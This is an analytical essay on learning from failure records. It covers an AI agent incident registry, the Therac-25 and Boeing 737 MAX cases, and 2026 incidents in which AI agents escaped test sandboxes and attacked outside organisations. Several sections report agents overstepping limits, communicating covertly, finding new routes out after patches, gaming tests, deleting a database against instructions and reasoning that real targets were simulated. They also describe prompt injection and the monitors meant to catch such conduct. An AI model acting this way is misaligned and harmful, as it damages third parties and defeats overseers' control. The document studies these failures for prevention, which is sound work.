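Language models can sort far more records than people can. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 types of risk or mark them as outside the list. The researchers treated agreement among all three as a sign of confidence. They trusted the results less for the 342 incidents about social harms, whose descriptions read like news stories, than for those about security flaws. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the models tend to make the same mistakes, as the tests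 on Colombian law suggested.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry because general databases rarely record details of how an AI agent failed, such as which tools it could use or whether anyone had to approve its actions. They collected 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Each record has a permanent number, a link to a source and a supporting quotation. If the source doesn't give a fact, the coder marks it as unknown.

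The registry separates real harm from demonstrations. The real harms include an incident in July 2025, when a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. EchoLeak, the flaw that let an email extract data from Microsoft's assistant, counts as a demonstration because no customer is known to have lost anything.

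| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| A system failed with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Researchers or a vendor disclosed a weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated a failure | 86 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues looked at the 336 records in which a generative AI agent, such as one that runs on a language model, took the action itself. Real harm occurred in 54% of the cases with fully autonomous agents and 8% of those with assistants. This gap doesn't show that autonomy makes agents several times as dangerous, because 76 of the 83 assistant records were disclosures or demonstrations by researchers and vendors, which seldom involve real harm, compared with 26 of the 59 for autonomous agents. Among the remaining records, harm occurred in 6 of 7 cases with assistants and 30 of 33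 with autonomous agents. Autonomous agents may still be more dangerous, but these figures can't show it.

The registry's figures also depend on who publishes. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and excluding them raises the share with real harm from 24% to 31%.

The registry's most practical use so far is to check what a safety test leaves out. The 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test of prompt injection, resemble 3 of the registry's 12 kinds of product or component, and all involve an attacker. An agent that passed every case could still delete a database unprompted, as Replit's agent reportedly did. A developer who reads the registry's 92 failures with no attacker would know to add tests for such failures.

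Kumar and colleagues do not test whether the registry prevents repeated failures, although their paper is subtitled *Toward Preventing Repeated AI Agent Failures*. They also say that the registry cannot show which safeguards work. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information about how any safeguard performed. Successful safeguards also seldom make news, so readers see very few cases where protection worked.

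One curator assigned or settled the original labels, and a second reviewer checked them all with those labels visible, so the researchers have no measure of how often two people working independently would agree. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in which failures the registry includes.

### Whether records change later decisions

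Some of the clearest evidence comes from software companies that counted their own flaws by type. In 2019, Microsoft reported that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year came from unsafe handling of memory, the type of flaw that includes Heartbleed. Google found a similar pattern in Android and began to write more of its new code in languages that prevent such mistakes. In 2024, it reported that memory flaws made up 24% of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76% in 2019.

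The counts plausibly mattered, because no single flaw would have justified changing the language that thousands of engineers write in. They were not the only influence, since programmers had known about the danger for decades and safer languages had recently become practical for this kind of work. Google had the records, the code and the authority to change it, whereas the editors of a public AI database have only the records.

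Paul and Nandy tested fixes drawn from records, though only in a laboratory. They sorted their 150 failures into 23 types and wrote a test for each type. They ran each test 100 times with and without each fix on a system of six components. One type closely resembles the "2+" fault, in which a value changes as it passes from one program to another. Making every component declare and check the type of data it accepts removed 92% of the failures at connections between components. With three or more of the fixes, the system recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes with basic monitoring alone.

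The tests and the fixes came from the same records, so the tests can't show how the fixes would handle a kind of failure that was not among the 150. Paul and Nandy also acknowledge that basic monitoring is an easy standard to beat, and that they tested nothing in live use. They do show that someone can turn incident reports into a rule for a whole class of failures and check that the rule works on known cases in that class.

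Other records of failures have been less useful. NASA's managers mostly didn't use their lessons-learned database. Companies patched software flaws but read the records of them too narrowly, and attackers exploited variants of the same flaws.

No study has compared how often failures recur in organisations that use AI incident databases and in similar ones that don't. Even that comparison could mislead, because careful organisations may be more likely to consult a database. Researchers could avoid this problem with an experiment. They could give teams a program with a planted fault that resembles a recorded one, and show the relevant records to a randomly chosen half of the teams before they review it. If 30% of teams would find the fault without the records and 50% with them, the experiment would need about 93 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

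Databases could also collect better evidence of whether people learn from recorded failures. The AI Incident Database already links some similar events involving the same system as variants of one incident. For each new failure, editors could add whether a similar one was already on record and whether the organisation had known about the earlier one. This would count the lessons people missed but not the ones they applied, since an office that reads about a failure and fixes its own system in time has nothing to report.

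## Three failures traced from the first lesson to the last

The people involved in a failure may revise their explanation of it several times over months or years, but a failure database usually gives only one. Enough documents are public to follow those revisions for a radiation machine in the 1980s, an airliner in 2018 and a group of AI agents in 2026.

### The Therac-25 radiation machine, 1985 to 1987

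The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the machines, and clinics in the United States and Canada installed 11 of them, according to a lecture by the computer scientist Dror Feitelson. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of the patients died. The engineer Nancy Leveson, who later developed CAST, reconstructed what happened with Turner in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no authority officially investigated the accidents, so the account of how AECL wrote and checked its software is incomplete.

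The machine could treat a patient directly with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into place. If the strong beam came on without the target in its path, the patient received an enormous dose. Earlier models had separate hardware to prevent this, but AECL relied on software in the Therac-25. AECL estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, in a safety analysis that left out programming errors.

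| Accident | What AECL concluded or did |
|---|---|
| June 1985, Georgia | Told the hospital's physicist that the machine could not have caused the injury |
| July 1985, Ontario | Suspected a faulty switch and redesigned that part |
| December 1985, Washington state | Told the hospital that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused the injury |
| March 1986, Texas | Could not reproduce the fault and suggested an electric shock |
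| April 1986, Texas | Told hospitals to disable one key on the keyboard |
| January 1987, Washington state | Found a second software fault, and later added independent hardware |

After the Ontario accident, AECL suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position to the computer. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, but they redesigned the mechanism and claimed that it was now at least 100,000 times safer. They also conceded that they were not certain of the cause, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Even if AECL had been 99% sure about the switch, there would still have been a 1% chance that the machine was as dangerous as before, so the expected number of accidents could have fallen by a factor of about 100 at most.

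It was reasonable to suspect the switch, but according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a summary of the case for students, investigators assumed that the hardware was at fault and looked only there. Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL for further changes in November 1985, including some to the software.

After the second Texas accident, the hospital's physicist and the operator found the fault by repeating what she had typed. If an operator chose the wrong treatment and corrected it within about eight seconds, the software could miss part of the correction and set the machine up partly for one treatment and partly for the other. AECL's engineer could not reproduce this until the physicist told him he had to type quickly.

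AECL then told hospitals to remove the cap from the key that operators used to go back and correct an entry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected this case-specific rule as inadequate, partly because AECL had not told hospitals what the danger was. The overdose in January 1987 came from a different fault, which did not depend on fast typing. The software used a counter to decide whether to check the turntable, and 0 meant no check was needed. The counter's maximum was 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to 0 and the software skipped the check.

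In February 1987 the FDA and its Canadian counterpart recommended that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment. The final plan that summer included hardware that could stop an overdose whatever mistake the software made. Unlike corrections to the code, this protected patients from software faults that nobody had yet found.

The shutdown seems proportionate, even though it may have delayed some patients' treatment and the machines had treated many people safely. There had been six known overdoses on 11 machines, and AECL had already been wrong about the cause more than once. Hospitals would have overgeneralised if they had given up computer-controlled radiotherapy. The Therac-20, an older model, turned out to have the same typing fault, but its separate hardware had cut off the beam before it could hurt anyone, so the fault was dangerous only on a machine that relied on software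 alone for protection.

AECL could have known much earlier that something was wrong, though it would be unfair to expect it to have guessed the eight-second fault in 1985. After the first accident, the physicist in Georgia asked whether the machine could deliver a beam without spreading it properly. By early 1986, AECL knew of the injuries in Georgia and Ontario, yet it told the hospital in Washington state that there had apparently been no similar cases. Each hospital therefore had to judge its own patient's injury as if it were the only one.

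Leveson and Turner's main conclusion was that fixing software errors one by one does not make a machine safe, because almost any complex program will do something unexpected under some conditions. They blamed poor software engineering and a design that relied on software alone. They also warned against taking the Therac-25 as typical, because most computer-related accidents have come from mistakes in what people asked the software to do, such as leaving out a condition it would have to handle, rather than from coding errors. A manufacturer that responded to the Therac-25 only by testing its code more thoroughly would have missed the more common problem.

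### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2020

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a new program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to give pilots instructions for recognising the problem and switching off the motors that moved the plane's tail surface. The instructions covered only this fault on this aircraft, and they depended on pilots carrying them out while other alarms were sounding.

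On 3 December, according to FlightGlobal, the FAA finished an analysis of what would happen if nobody corrected the design. It estimated 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional committee investigating the crashes, asked why the FAA had not grounded the plane then. The FAA replied that it had acted within about a week of the crash, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*.

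The estimated average of one fatal crash about every three years overstated the immediate risk, because it covered decades in which thousands of these planes would be flying, and airlines had fewer than 400 at the time. If each of the 4,800 planes flew for 25 to 45 years, the estimate implied one crash in roughly 8,000 to 14,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. At that rate, the chance of another crash in the next four months or so was only 1% to 2%, even if pilots received no instructions. Boeing was already working on a repair, so the FAA's decision to let the plane keep flying looks defensible if its estimate was sound.

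There was already some evidence against assuming that crews would cope. AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience* reports that a different crew had dealt with a similar failure on the Lion Air plane's previous flight. The crew the next day did not use the procedure. If the FAA had been choosing between assuming that 99% of crews would cope and assuming that 60% would, one success and one failure would have favoured the lower figure by about 24 to 1. This ratio is probably a little too high, because a crash always becomes public and a crew that copes may go unnoticed. Lion Air's second crew had also flown without the new instructions, so the FAA could hope that later crews would do better.

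On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The pilots switched the system off, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand, and they switched the system back on. The instructions failed even though the crew had begun to follow them. The FAA's own estimate had made such a crash very improbable, so the crash was strong evidence that the estimate was too low. The FAA completed another analysis on 12 March and grounded the 737 MAX the next day.

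The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, drew a different kind of lesson that September. Its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) concerns what designers can expect pilots to do. Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement quickly and respond correctly. But in both crashes the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, and according to Aerospace America, Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to them all at once.

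The NTSB made seven recommendations. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking every likely alarm into account, and to require the same of manufacturers of other airliners certified in the United States wherever they had relied on pilots responding promptly. It also asked for better ways to check such assumptions. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reported that FAA guidance had allowed manufacturers to make them without clear direction about several alarms at once. This general principle about the reliability of safety estimates also applies to aircraft without MCAS.

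Boeing could have learned this before anyone died by testing pilots with all the alarms sounding. After the first crash, investigators could also see from the flight recorder which alarms had sounded. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* lists at least three missed opportunities to catch the faulty sensor, which suggests that a check of the sensor alone could also have saved the Lion Air plane.

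Boeing's repair made MCAS compare two sensors, according to Air101 (2019). That would plausibly have prevented both crashes, but it would do nothing about systems on other aircraft whose designers had overestimated pilots. Boeing's board went further, recommending a new safety organisation within the company and a review of the assumptions behind its cockpit designs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Boeing and the FAA also said they had followed the same safety practices that had produced trustworthy aircraft for years. This is a fair argument against distrusting every Boeing plane. But if the practices were the same, other designs could contain the same mistaken assumption about pilots, so it is also an argument for checking them.

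The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. That was a large overreaction by the FAA's December 2018 estimate, but two crashes in less than five months had discredited the estimate, and the agency had no other figure it could trust. A short grounding in November 2018, while Boeing tested pilots with the full set of alarms, might have been the better broad precaution, though this is easier to recommend now than it was then.

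Congress also ordered a review of the FAA's method. In 2022 a panel of the National Academies of Sciences recommended 13 improvements, The Columbian reported, although the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel. The panel wanted officials to consider the uncertainty in an estimate as well as the estimate itself. If the range of plausible risks includes values on both sides of the limit, officials know too little to say that the aircraft passes, according to the panel's report, *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). In nearly four years, the lesson had broadened from a directive about one system on one model to how the FAA calculates risk for every airliner.

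### AI agents that broke into outside systems, 2026

AI developers test how well their most capable models can break into computers, so they know what safeguards to add before releasing them. They run these tests in a *sandbox*, a set of computers that should have no route to the outside world, and they switch off the filters that normally block such work. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations during tests.

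In its first statements, OpenAI stressed that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the test, according to Fortune (2026). In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI described earlier warnings. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm alerted staff to similar activity, but those on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a service that many tests shared.

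Over the next two days, OpenAI's staff closed the weak points they had found, withdrew a shared password and restricted what agents could do with the service. Tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents found another way to leave messages and a different flaw that let them reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI linked that attack to its agents.

The repair was a rule written for that one case, and it held for about a day. Like some of the software patches that Maddie Stone studied, it closed one route and left others open. Rebuilding the service had also erased the agents' messages, but only as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The managers who handled the breakdown had not understood that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

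Some of their colleagues did know, so the problem was partly that the information never reached the right people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI agrees, with hindsight, that some of them should have prompted an earlier response. It does not say how many similar alarms turned out to be harmless, so it is hard to judge how much the June alarm should have stood out. But the staff who investigated that alarm found agents communicating during a test meant to keep them apart, which was a good reason to stop the test whatever the rate of false alarms.

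### Faulty tests and learned tendencies

One possible lesson from these incidents is that the tests were badly set up, because someone left a connection open or gave agents an impossible task. If that were the whole explanation, developers could fix the tests and worry less about models in ordinary use. Another possible lesson is that the models tend to pursue a goal by any route they can find, so the same behaviour could appear wherever an agent has a difficult goal and a way round the rules. Both can be true of one incident, since an agent with this tendency still needs an opportunity. Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing only the test or only the model.

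Anthropic changed its view of its own incidents within about a month. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations across six of them. Those six runs took place in a sandbox belonging to Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training.

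Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this does not measure how often a Claude model will attack a real system when it can. To measure that, Anthropic would need to know how many runs had both an open connection and a hard enough task. If 60 did, the rate would be 10%, and if 6,000 did, it would be 0.1%.

The three models also behaved differently under similar conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 considered that possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer, internal model stopped when it found evidence that the target was real. A faulty test cannot explain this difference, though the targets and tasks also differed. Anthropic said the pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better, but that three cases were too few to be confident.

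On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in one of its tests. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a connection left open by mistake could not explain what happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, described a failure of operational security and two problems with the models. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them go on treating the targets as simulated, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

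Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models, so it could have considered them in July. Its first lesson was probably too narrow, but its stated reasons for caution were sound, and it revised the lesson quickly when new evidence arrived.

OpenAI's evidence also points to both explanations. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that its customers' products use, and found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

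That fall shows how much the conditions matter, but the models had also learned some of the behaviour in training. OpenAI searched its training records and found that agents had increasingly probed for ways round their restrictions during one of the runs that produced the main model, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI calls the July attack an outlier that needed an unusual combination of events, but it also describes cheating on tests as a common problem in all the most capable language models. Both can be true, because a common tendency may lead to disaster only in unusual conditions.

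To test the influence of training, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating and then put it through simulated security tests. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several released models did so to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but it does not show that such rewards caused the real incidents, because Anthropic chose tasks it knew were flawed. In the spring, it had flagged more than 10% of the tasks in its normal training for various problems and fixed them before putting them back.

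### How far each organisation took the lesson

METR, the research organisation that ran the experiment with software developers, worked with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to investigate OpenAI's incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI identified looking up answers online as a main cause. Wijk and colleagues thought that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how the scoring worked.

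The difference affects the fix. Hiding the answers more carefully would help if the agents were only looking for answers, but many of them already had one that would have passed. They kept going because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained their answer, which OpenAI's version did not do.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages took part in the attack, or 58%, but the same share would not necessarily do so in another test. Some agents read the messages and refused to take part, and any that left without writing would not be counted in the 1,200. Agents also urged one another on, so 700 participants are much weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions would be. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read much of the material. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, and the investigation did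 not cover OpenAI's planned fixes or the warnings from training.

METR has also argued for a broader lesson. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it published a report in May on 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping a sandbox or faking results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their most capable internal models for the report. Such behaviour was therefore known at more than one developer before July. METR now wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced it, and whether developers' planned fixes would address the cause.

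Google's part is mainly its contribution to that report. Meta gave a narrow explanation of its own incident in August. It attributed the breach to a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was still investigating, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) calls the statement brief and vague, and the AI Incident Database notes that Meta had not confirmed which model was involved. Meta may have been right about the misconfiguration, but that explains only how its model could reach another company, not why it attacked one.

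| Organisation | What it concluded about the tests | What it concluded about the models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 5–6 July | Close the weak points found in one service | Nothing yet |
| Anthropic, 30 July | Check every connection and monitor outside testers | Probably a minor factor, but more testing needed |
| Meta, early August | The testing company made a mistake | Nothing yet |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Use several independent barriers and monitor tests more closely | Training had rewarded cheating and other unwanted behaviour |
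| Anthropic, 31 August | Use several barriers, give explicit limits and check that tasks are solvable | The models reasoned badly about what was real and did harm to finish a task |
| METR | Record and investigate such incidents at every developer | Look for causes in training |

Irregular ran the tests in which both Anthropic's and Meta's models got out, so the two incidents are not independent evidence about how often AI companies leave connections open. Any other developer that uses Irregular has an immediate reason to check its own tests. But the shared testing company does not explain why models from two different companies attacked real targets once they could reach them.

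In a letter to Meta, US Senator Blunt Rochester rejected misconfiguration as an excuse (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked for federal standards on how developers test and contain their most capable models and what they must disclose. These standards would apply even to developers with no known incident, which is a wide scope to draw from a few cases. But they would work whether the cause was an operator's mistake or a model looking for ways out, since a secure sandbox helps against both.

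OpenAI drew the broadest lesson, calling the attack a "warning shot" for the world and telling organisations in every industry to prepare for attackers who use groups of AI agents. The attack is good evidence that agents can carry out such attacks. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would do so unprompted, since these agents had no customer safeguards and OpenAI had asked them to practise breaking into software.

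### Whether OpenAI's fixes held

By late August OpenAI had adopted measures meant to cover failures it had not yet seen. It tightened network access with several independent controls and began to monitor the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they used tools in training or tests. Staff had to pause the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, this estimate concerns the same attack that prompted the monitoring, and OpenAI had already used what it learned from that attack to improve the monitor.

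On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to other incidents over the summer, in which agents probed American government websites.

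An agent still found another route out despite OpenAI's new barriers, even though restricting network access had been one of the company's main aims. We can't tell from one escape whether the barriers made escapes rarer, because that depends on how many attempts they blocked. The harm also seems to have been much smaller than in July.

OpenAI's response changed the most. In July it had restarted its tests two days after finding that agents had taken control of an internal service. In September it stopped a whole category of work after one agent contacted a chatbot. If the agent's behaviour came from a flaw in one filter, the pause was broader than the evidence required. But OpenAI had already closed one set of weak points and watched agents find others, so it had reason to think that repairing the filter would not be enough.

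The pause holds back safety work as well as business. OpenAI learns what its models will do by testing them with tools, and it cannot find out whether a new safeguard works without running some of those tests. Anthropic faced the same problem in the summer. It restarted its security tests once it had a program that could block an attempted escape as it happened. It also asked outside testers to have each model try to break out of the sandbox, under close supervision and with no internet connection, before the real test began.
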